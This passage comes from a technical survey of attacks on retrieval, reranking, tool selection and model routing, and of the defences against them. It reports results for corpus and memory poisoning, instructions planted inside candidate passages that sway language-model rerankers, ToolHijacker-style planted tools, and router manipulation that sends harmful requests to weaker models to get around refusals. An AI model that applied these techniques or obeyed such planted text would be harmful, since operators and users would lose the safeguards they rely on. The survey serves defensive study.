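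Habler and colleagues also scanned a million ordinary web passages. At the same budget, a reviewer would have had to check 2,000 entries, all of which scored below 10. The hubs in the small collections had scored between 13 and 17. This gap is encouraging, but the million passages included no planted hub, so the scan measured only false alarms at that scale.

HubScan can miss a hub that targets a single topic. One test included ten of these and 15 harmless hubs that appeared in results for queries on every topic. The harmless hubs used up the whole alert budget, so the scan found none of the ten. A scan using only queries on the targeted topic found all ten. The shop would therefore have to scan separately for refunds, repairs and every other subject that matters.

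The attackers in these tests did not know about HubScan, and Habler and colleagues leave attackers who do know about it to future work. Chen and colleagues' attack was not designed to evade hub detection either, but the two hub tests they tried found none of the planted documents. One test counted how often an entry was a near neighbour, and the other counted the links that led to it. Documents that are retrieved often for one topic do not stand out in a count over the whole collection.

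Li and colleagues tried a simpler scan that removes any entry whose count is more than twice the median, where the median excludes entries that searches never return. The table shows the percentage of top-ten places that planted vectors held before and after the scan.

| Collection | Attacker with full copy, before | After | Attacker with no copy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 7.1 | 93.4 | 91.9 |
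| MS MARCO | 54.9 | 1.5 | 39.0 | 17.4 |
| Natural Questions | 52.9 | 1.6 | 81.5 | 68.1 |

The scan almost eliminated the first attack with little loss of recall, but it often failed against the second. It used stored passages as test queries, while the attacker with no copy had placed vectors near typical questions, which occupy somewhat different regions from passages. Habler and colleagues also drew their test queries from stored entries, so their evaluation may share this weakness. HubScan accepts real user questions, and the shop would do well to supply some.

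Another option is to transform the embeddings so that hubs form less easily. Li and colleagues tested three such methods, and the one with the best balance cut the planted share to 2–12% but reduced recall to 59–77%. The shop would lose far more genuine passages this way than it does with the approximate search it already uses.

### Checking entries before they go in

A periodic scan leaves a hub free to act until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, moved the count to the moment when an entry arrives. Their check keeps M sentinel queries, which stand in for the questions users ask, and calculates for each new entry

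h = (sentinel queries whose top ten the entry would enter) / M

It quarantines the entry if h reaches a threshold. The main test used 5,571 sentinels and a threshold that let through about 99% of ordinary documents. An entry reached that threshold if it would appear in the results for about four sentinels.

At the main setting, the check caught every hub that the researchers created directly as a vector. Over five runs, it caught an average of 91% of hubs made from text. The check takes 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add a document.

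The false alarms are a bigger problem. The check stopped only 1.2% of random documents, but it stopped 86% of the 1,000 documents retrieved most often without any attack. In the test collection of 100,000 documents, that would mean roughly 1,200 false alarms, about 860 of them among those 1,000 documents. At the shop, the check would likely quarantine the general page on returns.

Pathak measured the check's effect on search quality using samples of 3,000 documents about COVID-19. A planted hub appeared in results about 1,200 times without the check and never with it. But even with no hub planted, the check lowered the ranking score nDCG by 28.5%. A version that removed documents after admission lowered it by 46.2%.

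In the runs with a planted hub, the version that removed documents kept 96.8% of the collection, but the documents it removed accounted for 64.3% of the relevant results that an unchecked search would have returned. Counting the remaining documents would not have revealed this loss. This experiment repeated the same 50 questions and drew its sentinels from them, so it may exaggerate the loss for a product with more varied traffic.

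Pathak and Sharma assumed that attackers knew about the original check, but their later paper, *Coverage Is Not Containment*, describes the attacks that check faced as non-adaptive. In it, they tested an attacker who knew the embedder, the threshold and every sentinel. The attacker used sets of ten documents, each relevant only to one chosen question, so none resembled a hub. In nearly all the sets, all ten documents passed the check, and on average a set took 9.96 of the ten places for that question.

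Pathak and Sharma also ran the attack through a complete pipeline, where the model Qwen2.5-7B repeated the planted claim for 88% of the chosen questions. The claim was a meaningless code, so it contradicted nothing the model had learned. A model might repeat a false statement about a familiar subject less often.

An admission check can also look at groups of entries. A check for batches of near-identical documents caught the original version of this attack every time, but the attacker then made the documents less alike. Planted documents that escaped a combination of group checks still took an average of 4.5 of the ten places.

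Pathak and Sharma argue that this weakness is unavoidable. When the shop adds ten pages about a new kind of headphones, those pages form the same sort of tight group as ten documents planted around one question. The best trained classifier, using every measurement available at admission, caught 4.2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also prove that the limit holds for any check that uses only the documents and a set of reference queries. The proof does not cover checks on who submitted the documents, but those checks need reliable identity records, which open channels often lack.

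### Filtering what the search returns

A filter that runs after a search can take into account the question and which entries came back together. Pathak and Sharma report that a detector that also used data on what users ask for caught all of the coordinated attacks at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

Several other filters work only while planted entries are a minority. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, which limits the influence of a few bad passages but offers no protection if all ten are planted. TrustRAG divides the top ten results into two groups by similarity and discards the group whose members are more alike. Against Li and colleagues' attack, it flagged 58% to 74% of the planted vectors, but those vectors had taken so many of the ten places that only one to three genuine documents remained after filtering.

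A filter can also do more harm than the attack. Chen and colleagues tested one called RAGDefender on sets of five results. When one of the five was planted, the filter removed it less than a quarter of the time, but removed more than 60% of the genuine passages. When none was planted, it still removed about 79% of the passages. A shop that installed it would usually lose the exception for defective goods even when nobody was attacking.

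The researchers did not redesign their attacks to get past TrustRAG or RAGDefender, so these results may overstate how well the filters work. Other common defences did little better against Chen and colleagues' documents. Rephrasing the users' questions left the attack's success rate at 34.5%, and reranking lowered it by less than five percentage points. A filter for unnatural text would have had to discard about 512,000 genuine documents to remove 20 of the 40 planted ones, and the remaining 20 would still have been retrieved for most of the questions. Cryptographic proof that the search ran correctly would not help, because the planted entries really were among the nearest entries it found.

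Combining embeddings with keyword search is more promising, because an entry at the centre of the embedding space has no special advantage when a search counts matching words. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested 50 attacks on a collection from the question-and-answer site Security Stack Exchange and found combined search effective against documents optimised for an embedder. An attacker who knows that a product uses both methods could optimise entries for both.

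For detecting planted entries in an agent's memory, information about how each entry arrived may be more useful than its content. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) considers attackers who control a few user accounts, a data feed or an internal program that writes to the memory. Its filter examines the metadata of retrieved memories, because a coordinated attack can leave a pattern there even if every text looks ordinary. The shop could check, for example, whether five memories about the same refund rule all came from accounts opened in the same week. A patient attacker could avoid that pattern by adding entries gradually from unrelated accounts.

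## Does a second selection stage catch the errors of the first?

Many products select in two stages. A reranker chooses among the passages that the index returned, and the language model chooses among shortlisted tools. The second stage can remove a bad item, but it cannot restore a good one that the first stage left out.

Suppose the shop's index returns the exception for defective goods among its 100 candidates for 90% of the questions that need it, and the reranker keeps it in the final five in 90% of those cases. The model then receives the exception for 81% of the questions that need it, and a perfect reranker could raise this only to 90%. A planted passage must also pass both stages. If the index returns it for 90% of questions and the reranker keeps it in half of those cases, it reaches the model for 45% of questions.

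### How much reranking improves a search

In *Decision Models as Rerankers*, Gruber (2026) compared 31 ways of reranking the same candidates on 35 test sets. Nine used ordinary rerankers, and the other 22 used decision models, a new kind of model that answers a question such as "Is this passage relevant to this query?" with a probability instead of text. The best method of each kind raised the average nDCG (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.426 to 0.540.

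The gain varied a lot between tests. On questions about web passages, the best reranker raised the score from 0.493 to 0.766. On chunks of 2,000 tokens, which Gruber considers closest to a real RAG product, a strong embedder already scored 0.579 and the best reranker reached 0.629. That test gave every chunk the relevance label of its whole document. On the shop's returns page, the chunk with the 30-day rule would have had the same label as the chunk with the exception, so the score doesn't measure whether a reranker can tell them apart.

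On two sets of mathematics and science questions, BM25's top 100 contained a relevant document for only 18% to 20% of the queries, so no reranker could help with the rest. On Touché-2020, a set of debate questions, all 31 systems made BM25's ranking worse.

### Planted passages that meet a reranker

Much of the early research on corpus poisoning used a retriever alone. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, retested three poisoning attacks on six language models and three question sets. The attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time with only a retriever, but 12% to 37% of the time when the system also cut documents into chunks and reranked them.

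The reranker may account for only part of the improvement, because Nie and colleagues added it together with chunking. Splitting a planted document can separate the words that get it retrieved from the false claim. With chunks of 128 characters, the best-matching chunk of a planted document typically kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question.

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) measured the effect of reranking by itself. The collection had 361,000 passages, plus one planted passage for each of 3,452 questions. The planted passages were already about as short as a chunk. The table gives percentages of questions. "Hybrid" means embeddings combined with BM25, and an attack succeeded if the model endorsed the planted answer.

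| Search | Planted passage in top ten | In top five | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 84.6 | 76.8 | 57.5 |
| Embeddings, then reranker | 73.2 | 62.4 | 46.8 |
| Hybrid | 79.2 | 68.1 | 52.3 |
| Hybrid, then reranker | 67.3 | 54.7 | 41.5 |

The model received the top five passages. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives 75% to 77% in every row. The reranker kept some planted passages away from the model, but those that got through misled it about as often as before. The model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is old, and a current one might be misled by fewer of them.

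Larger rerankers helped somewhat more. The reranker in the table has 22 million parameters, and one with 220 million lowered the top-ten figure to 68.4%.

These attackers had not prepared for a reranker. When Qian's attack also accounted for the reranker's scores, the planted passage reached the top ten for 79.4% of questions, which undid about half of the reranker's benefit. Against hybrid search with a reranker, the figure rose from 67.3% to 71.6%. Preparing each passage took about three times as long. Qian tested this only against the smallest reranker, and the attacker used a reranker from the same family.

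Nie and colleagues designed their own attack for chunking and reranking, and it did much better, succeeding 89% to 96% of the time in the full pipeline. The older attacks had succeeded about that often against a retriever alone. The attacker had open models of the same type as the target's but did not know the target's chunk size. Smaller chunks reduced the success rate, but it stayed above 70%. With four defences that work after retrieval, it was still between 65% and 86%.

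The two adapted attacks differ too much to compare directly. Adapting an attack works because a reranker ranks passages higher when they answer the question directly and make sense by themselves, and a false passage can do both.

A different check, majority voting, worked better in Qian's tests. The model answered from each of the five passages separately, and the majority answer became the final one. Combined with hybrid search and reranking, voting cut the original attack's success rate from 57.5% to 25.6%, but answers took six times as long.

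### Instructions inside a candidate

Some products use a general language model as a reranker, as Fin's engineers did for a time. If one of the candidates contains an instruction to the reranker, the model may follow it. The second stage then has a weakness that the first lacks, because an embedder only converts text into numbers and cannot follow instructions.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated and extended an earlier experiment on this problem. They gave a model two or four candidate passages, noted which it preferred, then added an instruction to one it had not chosen and asked again. One type of instruction told the model to choose that passage, and the other changed the definition of relevance.

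Yin and colleagues tested three ranking formats, in which the model compared two passages (pairs), picked the best of four (sets) or put four in order (lists). The table shows how often, in percent, the altered passage came first. It leaves out direct commands in lists, for which the researchers had to use different wording.

| Model | Pairs, command | Pairs, new definition | Sets, command | Sets, new definition | Lists, new definition |
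|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 3 | 73 | 71 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 8 | 87 | 84 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96 | 95 | 90 | 96 | 97 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99 | 71 | 95 | 91 | 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | no valid lists |

Larger models were generally easier to sway, with exceptions among the Qwen3 models. Larger models also tended to be better rerankers, so a developer who picks a reranker by its accuracy on clean data may well pick a more vulnerable one.

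Yin and colleagues then reranked BM25's top 100 results for a standard set of web questions. BM25 alone scored an nDCG of 0.506, and reranking with Llama-3.3-70B raised this to 0.729. When the irrelevant candidates contained instructions, Llama's score fell to between 0.07 and 0.30, depending on the type of instruction and its position. Most of the other models also scored below BM25 alone, so the search would have been better without a reranker.

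That is a worst case, because every irrelevant candidate contained an instruction. An attacker who planted one passage could do much less damage to the overall ranking, but might only need that passage to reach the top. The researchers added the instructions after BM25 had chosen the candidates, so they did not test whether a retriever would still return the altered passages.

The attack barely affected Flan-T5-XL. Without an attack it scored 0.695, the same as Llama-3.1-8B, so poor ranking does not explain its resistance. Yin and colleagues think its architecture protects it, since one part of the model reads the whole input before another part writes the answer. It may also be worse at following instructions, which would explain why it never produced a valid list.

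The experiment did not cover rerankers that score one passage at a time, such as the one Intercom trained for Fin, so its results don't show that these rerankers are safe or that they are equally vulnerable. An attack can also work without an obvious command. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, added fluent text to product descriptions, which moved a product's average rank from an expected 5.5 to between 2.4 and 5.3 with four small open models.

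### Reading only the start of a document

A reranker can also fail without any attacker. Many rerankers limit how much text they accept, and developers often set a lower limit to save money. The reranker then scores only the beginning of a long document.

Gruber tested this on 10,000 German documents with a median length of about 8,400 tokens. Answers could be anywhere in a document. Each first stage returned 20 documents, and every reranker scored them twice, once using the first 1,024 tokens of each document and once using the first 8,192. The table shows the nDCG scores for Voyage Rerank 2.5, one of the strongest commercial rerankers.

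| First stage | Without reranking | Reranked on 1,024 tokens | Reranked on 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, first sample of questions | 0.564 | 0.441 | 0.670 |
| BM25, second sample | 0.655 | 0.510 | 0.712 |
| Qwen3 embedder | 0.550 | 0.454 | 0.664 |
| Mistral embedder | 0.257 | 0.307 | 0.364 |

When the rerankers saw only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, all 31 systems scored below both BM25 and the Qwen3 embedder, but with the longer limit, 23 of them clearly improved on the Qwen3 embedder. Only the weak Mistral embedder gained from almost every reranker even at the shorter limit, presumably because its own ranking was worse than one based on the first 1,024 tokens.

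A developer may not know that a reranker is cutting documents short. Cohere's documentation says in one place that Rerank 3.5 splits long documents and processes every piece, and in another that it cuts them at 4,096 tokens by default. Gruber put a sentence that answered a query at different points in a document of about 7,000 tokens. Rerank 3.5 scored the document 0.85 when the sentence was near the start, but 0.02 when it was more than 5,000 tokens in, the same as without the sentence. Cohere's newer Rerank 4 models found the sentence in every position.

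The shop would have this problem if its returns policy were one long document with the exception for defective goods near the end. The index could return the policy and the reranker could then push it out of the top five, with no error in the log. Splitting the policy into shorter passages would avoid this, as long as the rule and its exception stayed in the same passage.

### Rerankers that copy the first ranking or refuse to rank

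Some of Gruber's decision models received all the candidates in a single request, listed in the order that BM25, the first stage, had ranked them. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, Perplexity's Decider v1.2 scored 0.787 in this format. When Gruber shuffled the candidates, its score fell to 0.657, below BM25's own 0.679, so part of the original score came from BM25's ranking. When the model judged each passage separately, and so could not see the order, it scored 0.800.

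OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna depended on the first ranking in another way. It gave the 100 candidates for a SciFact query only four or five different scores, and tied candidates kept their original order. For 32% of the queries, its top ten were the same as BM25's.

A reranker that copies the first stage's ranking is a poor check on it, and an operator who compares the two rankings could mistake their agreement for confirmation. Copying does little harm when the first ranking is good, and some newer models copy less. Perplexity's Decider v1.3, for example, lost only 0.049 when the order was shuffled. Gruber also warns that tools and memories usually arrive in no meaningful order, so a model that depends on order may do worse with them.

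Two decision models sometimes produced no ranking. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the 6,003 queries, and Google's content filter blocked 6.8% of those sent to Gemini Decision 1, although all the documents came from well-known public collections. The filter reacted to words in the candidate documents. One German forum page appeared in 61 blocked queries from one test set and in none that passed the filter.

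A single page can therefore block reranking for every candidate listed with it. An attacker might plant such a page, though Gruber did not test this. Resending the blocked candidates one at a time limits the damage, because the filter then usually removes only the page that triggered it.

### Choosing a tool from a shortlist

When an agent chooses tools, the language model makes the second selection, but only from the retriever's shortlist. If the shop's retriever leaves out "refund payment", even a perfect model cannot make the refund unless it searches again. A task that needs two tools depends on the retriever finding both, so if each search independently succeeded 90% of the time, the agent would have both tools in 81% of cases.

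A planted tool can do harm even if the model never chooses it. Suppose the shop's shortlist has three places and "refund payment" normally comes third. If a planted tool ranks higher, "refund payment" drops off the list and the agent can no longer refund the customer.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolHijacker, an attack meant to make the model choose a planted tool. It assumes the attacker can publish a tool on an open platform from which the agent may load tools. The attacker knows roughly which task to target, such as weather questions, but not how users will word their requests. They cannot see the other tools, the retriever, the model or the length of the shortlist, and they cannot send test queries, but they can build a substitute system and practise on it.

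The researchers tested eight language models and four retrievers on two sets of tasks. On one set, MetaTool, the retriever put the planted tool on the shortlist every time. GPT-4o chose the planted tool in 96.4% of cases when the attacker's substitute system used a different model. Newer models may be harder to fool, but the perfect retrieval rate does not depend on the language model.

Two defences that train a model to ignore instructions inside data, StruQ and SecAlign, did not stop the attack, which succeeded 99.7% of the time against StruQ. A detector that checks whether a text can distract a model from a known task failed to identify the planted tools. Filters for unnatural text caught some of the planted descriptions, but one filter, set to a false alarm rate below 1%, missed 86% of the descriptions from the more fluent version of the attack.

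*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) considers a more ordinary threat, a legitimate provider who dishonestly tries to win more business than equally good competitors. This attacker can see every tool in the marketplace and receives usage statistics and a sample of user queries. They can edit their own tool's name and description but not its parameters, and they may not know which model the agents use.

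Sneh and colleagues used ten tasks with five real tools each, so an even split would give each tool 20% of the calls. After the attack, the average share for a targeted tool rose to 34% with Llama 3.1, 46% with Qwen 2.5, 49% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 51% with Grok 3 Mini, 74% with GPT-OSS and 82% with DeepSeek. These are the best results from ten rounds of editing, so they somewhat overstate the attack's effect. Even so, adding cruder, fixed text to the descriptions worked better on five of the six models.

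All five tools were in the model's context from the start, so this experiment measured only the second selection. A retriever might have left out some of the edited tools or ranked them higher. Sneh and colleagues found that rewording the descriptions and filtering out unnatural text both made the choices more even, but they regard the weakness as unsolved. Rewording seems more promising against fluent descriptions because it does not depend on recognising suspicious ones.

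Approving a tool once may not be enough. Shi and colleagues cite research on the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting agents to tools), which found that a provider can change a tool's description after the agent has approved it.

### When the two stages fail together

The chance that a bad item gets past both selections is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails)

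If each stage misses 10% of bad items and the stages' mistakes are independent, 1% of bad items get through both. If both stages miss the same items, the second catches none of the first's errors and 10% still get through.

Qian's figures can be used to check roughly whether BM25 and the reranker work independently. Originally, 76.8% of questions had a planted passage in the top five. Adding BM25 alone cut that share to 89% of its original level, and adding the reranker alone cut it to 81%. If the two effects were independent, adding both would cut it to 72% of its original level, or about 55.3% of questions. The measured figure was 54.7%. Matching words and scoring the query and passage together seem to have caught largely different passages, at least while the attacker ignored both.

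The two stages' errors are no longer independent when someone writes a passage to satisfy both stages. Nie and colleagues found that chunking and reranking stopped most of the older attacks but few of their own. A developer who estimates the safety of two stages from attacks aimed at only one will overestimate it.

Two stages can also share a weakness without an attacker. If the embedder and the reranker both read only the start of a document, both will miss an answer near the end. The Mistral embedder in Gruber's test shortened 7,131 of the 10,000 documents to fit its limit. Training can create a shared weakness too. Intercom trained Fin's retriever partly on scores from a reranker, which probably improved the retriever but may also have taught it some of the reranker's mistakes.

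A second selection stage is an especially weak check on tool selection, because the retriever and the language model both choose tools based on what the providers wrote about them. Providers would have less control over records of who published a tool, what data it can reach and what it did in a test run.

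## What does a router change about safety?

A router controls which model reads a request, and therefore which model's safety training applies to it, whereas the index, the reranker and the tool retriever control what the model reads. If the large model would refuse a harmful request and the small one would comply, the router's choice determines whether the product does harm.

### How a harmful request reaches the weakest model

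Suppose someone asks the online shop's agent how to fake a receipt. The question is short, uses common words and needs no calculation, so a router would probably rate it as easy. If the router weighs predicted accuracy against cost, as many do, it would then choose the small model, with a score of, for example, 0.84 against 0.70 for the larger one.

Neither score reflects whether the model would refuse. A developer could subtract a penalty from each score, equal to μ times the predicted chance of a harmful answer. If the small model would comply with a harmful request 60% of the time and the large one 5%, the router would choose the large model once μ exceeded about 0.25 (the 0.14 gap in scores divided by the 0.55 gap in compliance). But the router would then have to predict harm as well as quality, which is a different task.

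*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested where routers send 50 harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each router sent to the stronger of its two models, and the same percentage for trivial coding questions. The first three routers listed are open routers from the RouteLLM project, each named after the method it uses to score queries.

| Router | Harmful prompts | Trivial coding questions |
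|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 4 | 100 |
| BERT classifier | 8 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B classifier | 48 | 92 |
| Random choice | 50 | 57 |
| Amazon Bedrock, Llama models | 69 | 32 |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude models | 10 | 30 |

The open routers chose between a strong model, GPT-4o, and a weak one, Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B complied with every harmful prompt, while GPT-4o complied with none unless the prompt used persuasion techniques. With this pair, using the three routers would have led to harmful answers to 96%, 92% and 52% of the harmful prompts without persuasion techniques. Choosing the model by coin toss would have led to harmful answers to 50%.

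The routers seem to have reacted more to a query's topic than to its difficulty. When Kassem and colleagues added coding or mathematics keywords to questions about other subjects, 98% of those that had gone to the weak model moved to GPT-4o. The bias toward sending harmful prompts to the weak model may come from the training data. Of the 48 harmful prompts that one router sent to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples it had been trained on. RouteLLM's data consists largely of votes on which of two answers is better, and a voter may well prefer a weak model's helpful answer to a strong model's refusal.

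The Bedrock results are harder to interpret because Kassem and colleagues did not report how often those models complied with harmful prompts. Sending 90% of those prompts to the smaller Claude model does little harm if that model refuses them. All the models in this experiment are now old, and today's small models may refuse far more often than Mistral-7B did. Routing is still a safety problem wherever one model in the pool is clearly more likely to comply than another.

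### Steering a router on purpose

A user can also try to influence the router's choice. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "control plane" for the programs that decide which language models a system calls and what each receives. A system has control plane integrity if hostile queries cannot subvert those decisions. The operator makes this testable by stating a policy, such as "at most half of all requests go to the expensive model", and an attack succeeds if it makes the system break the policy.

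This property is separate from the robustness of the models. In the experiments, the language models mostly ignored the text that attackers added to a question and answered the question normally, but the same text changed the router's decision.

Shafran and colleagues attacked four open routers on three sets of questions. The attacks raised the share of questions sent to the strong model from between 43% and 81% to between 88% and 100%. Answer quality hardly suffered. Scores on open-ended questions changed by at most 0.1 on a ten-point scale, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed by between −1 and +5 percentage points. On school mathematics, where the strong model was much better, accuracy rose from between 44% and 50% to between 63% and 67%.

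Commercial routers varied more. These attacks were prepared on the open routers, without any knowledge of how the commercial ones worked:

- At Unify, 79% to 91% of the questions that had gone to the weak model moved to the strong one, and the cost of 72 questions rose from 13 cents to between 21 and 23 cents.
- At OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 attack texts moved every question to GPT-4o, which raised the cost from 3 cents to 25. The other 31 had no effect.
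- NotDiamond already sent 82% of questions to the strong model, and the attack moved only 15% to 21% of the rest.

These attacks cost the operator money, but they don't make harmful answers more likely. If the expensive model is also the more careful one, the attacks make harmful answers less likely. The safety problem comes from pushing requests to the cheaper model.

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on routers by their goal. Cost escalation sends easy questions to the expensive model. Quality hijacking sends hard questions to the weak model, usually by tampering with another person's request on its way to the router. Safety bypass sends a harmful request to whichever model is least likely to refuse it.

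Cost escalation was the easiest to achieve, and the strongest attack usually rerouted more than 85% of the targeted questions. Quality hijacking mostly rerouted fewer than 60%, though it cut one router's score on school mathematics from 38 to 15.

To test safety bypass, Zhang and colleagues used 50 harmful questions, each in a plain version and four jailbreak versions worded to get past a model's refusals. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of these 250 prompts, and Mixtral, the weak model, to 76%. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from the whole system before and after the most effective attack on each router.

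| Router | Harmful answers, no attack | Harmful answers, attack | Sent to weak model, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 42.8 | 73.4 | 96.2 |
| Similarity to past queries | 45.2 | 58.9 | 72.6 |
| BERT classifier | 45.2 | 52.4 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3-8B classifier | 40.4 | 50.8 | 67.0 |

For the worst router, the change of model explains nearly the whole increase. Weighting each model's own rate by its share of the prompts gives 0.962 × 76% + 0.038 × 10.4%, or 73.5%, almost exactly what the researchers measured. This calculation does not assume that the added text made either model less safe.

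The "no attack" column probably understates the danger in an ordinary product. Zhang and colleagues set each router's threshold so that half of these harmful prompts went to each model, whereas a real operator would set it using everyday questions. Kassem and colleagues found that a matrix factorization router at its default threshold sent 96% of harmful prompts to the weak model without any attack, so an attack could increase that share only slightly.

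### A detector in front of the router

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called RerouteGuard, a small classifier that compares each new request with a few normal ones and blocks it if it looks manipulated. The check takes about 9 milliseconds. In the main tests, RerouteGuard detected over 99% of attacks and wrongly blocked fewer than 2.5% of normal requests on average. It wrongly blocked about 4% of legitimate but difficult questions.

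Existing safety filters did not reliably distinguish attacks on routers from normal requests. Llama Guard did about as well as guessing, since text that changes a router's choice need not be harmful. Prompt Guard, which looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions, caught most attacks but also flagged nearly every normal request. A majority vote among four routers stopped almost no attacks, because the same added text worked on most of them.

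Attackers who knew about RerouteGuard and had full access to the router and the detector did better than those who didn't know about it. They succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without the defence. Informed attackers who could see only the scores from both never succeeded. Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on attacks that push easy questions to the expensive model, and used similar attacks in the main tests, so it is less certain how well the detector works against attacks meant to bypass safety measures.

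False alarms could also outnumber attacks. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, a 2.5% false-alarm rate would block about 25 legitimate requests for each attack stopped. An operator could reroute flagged requests instead of blocking them, but the right destination depends on the attacker's goal. Sending them all to the strong model stops attackers from bypassing safety but helps those trying to run up the operator's costs. Sending them all to the weak model keeps costs down but lets the safety bypass succeed.

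A simpler protection against safety bypass is to include only models that would be acceptable for every request. Then neither an attack nor a routing mistake can send a request to an unsafe model. The operator may lose some of the savings that justified the router, since this rule often excludes the cheapest models.

### Can a router make a product safer?

Different models fail on different requests, so a router that always picked one that would behave well could be safer than any single model. Some operators already route with safety in mind. The open-source vLLM Semantic Router, for example, checks requests for jailbreaks before it picks a model.

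In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) examined how much a safety router helps, using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They trained routers on some categories and tested them on others, because a safety router matters most for requests unlike those it was trained on. They then compared each router with the best single model in its pool.

The result depends on how the researcher picks that single model. Suppose one model is safest on the fraud and violence questions used for training, and another is safest on the copyright questions used for testing. An operator who has only the training results would deploy the first model. A researcher who already has the test results can compare the router with the second, which no operator could have known to pick in advance.

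In pools of two models, the model chosen with hindsight gave harmful answers to 18.73% of the test requests on average. The model chosen in advance gave them to 22.99%, and the router to 22.28%. Compared with the hindsight choice, the router looks harmful:

22.28 − 18.73 = +3.55 percentage points

Compared with the choice made in advance, the same router on the same requests looks slightly helpful:

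22.28 − 22.99 = −0.71 percentage points

The table gives harm rates in percent for larger pools.

| Models in pool | Best single model, hindsight | Best single model, in advance | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7 | 23.0 | 22.3 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 19.5 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 13.9 |
| 44 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 8.2 |

With all 44 models, comparing a router with whichever model did best in hindsight is meaningless. In every round of testing, at least one model happened to give no harmful answers, so even a perfect router could only have tied with it.

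The router's advantage over the model chosen in advance is small, and the median difference was zero for every pool size. In 91% of the two-model cases, the router sent every test request to the model an operator would have picked in advance. About 98% of its average gain in those pools came from cases where it sent every request to a single better model, which an operator could do without a router.

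The router did much better when the test and training requests came from the same categories. On these requests, it beat the hindsight choice by 2.4 points in two-model pools. A shop whose customers keep asking the same kinds of questions could benefit from a safety router, at least until a new kind of harmful request appears.

Choosing the comparison model with hindsight can only distort the comparison in one direction, because it picks the model with the lowest harm rate on the test. The size of the distortion varies widely. Bhatti and Vaddina found a large distortion in only one of seven safety datasets, and three of the seven passed the statistical test they had fixed beforehand. In the main dataset, much of the distortion came from 100 copyright requests. Without them, the extra distortion caused by new categories fell from 4.1 points to 1.1 in two-model pools. On a major routing benchmark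 with 20 models, choosing the comparison model with hindsight made no difference.

The result also depends on how harm is measured. Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either of two automated judges rated it harmful. With 44 models, the gap between the hindsight choice and the advance choice was 11.3 points under this rule but 1.2 points under one of the judges alone.

Choosing a model only for its low harm rate can also lead to more refusals of harmless requests. The least harmful of the 44 models refused such requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A shop that used it for everything would turn away more customers with legitimate questions.

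### Choosing a model before the attack arrives

An agent can encounter an attack after the router has chosen a model. For example, a customer asks an ordinary refund question, and the router sends it to a small model. The agent then searches old support tickets and retrieves one with planted instructions, which the router could not have detected from the customer's message.

AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, tests cases where the user's request is harmless but a tool returns a result that contains an attacker's instructions. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated how much a router could gain if it knew in advance how every model's complete run would end, but had to commit to one model before the run began.

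One comparison covered 949 scenarios and five configurations, each a model with or without an added defence. The best single configuration did harm in about 20 scenarios (2.1%). All five did harm in about 5 of the scenarios (0.5%), so a perfect router would have prevented harm in about 15 of the 20, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. The gain over a configuration chosen in advance would have been 1.8 points. Across all the comparisons, the gain stayed below two points.

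A real router must choose a configuration using only the user's request. Bhatti and Vaddina trained one on these scenarios, and for every scenario it picked the configuration an operator would have picked in advance, so it gave no improvement.

The limit of two points is specific to this benchmark. One configuration was already nearly safe, which left little for a router to improve, and most of the analysis covers a single family of attacks. A router might improve safety much more if its models had complementary weaknesses, but Bhatti and Vaddina found no dataset in which agents' models naturally had them. The limit also doesn't apply to a router that can switch models after a suspicious tool result, though Bhatti and Vaddina found no study that tested such switching against an attack.

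In the same data, adding a defence to one model reduced harm much more than choosing among good models did. GPT-4o did harm in 47.7% of runs without a defence and 6.8% with the strongest defence. The shop would probably gain more from protecting its small model against planted instructions than from having the router avoid that model.

### ChatGPT's router

The router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025 increased the use of reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports, citing OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that the share of free users who used a reasoning model rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

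The Decoder reported that some users found the router opaque and unreliable, and that some suspected OpenAI of using it to send costly requests to cheaper models. OpenAI soon let users choose a fast or a thinking mode themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite a news report of a safety bypass in which an attacker added a short phrase to a harmful request and got an answer from a faster, less secure model.

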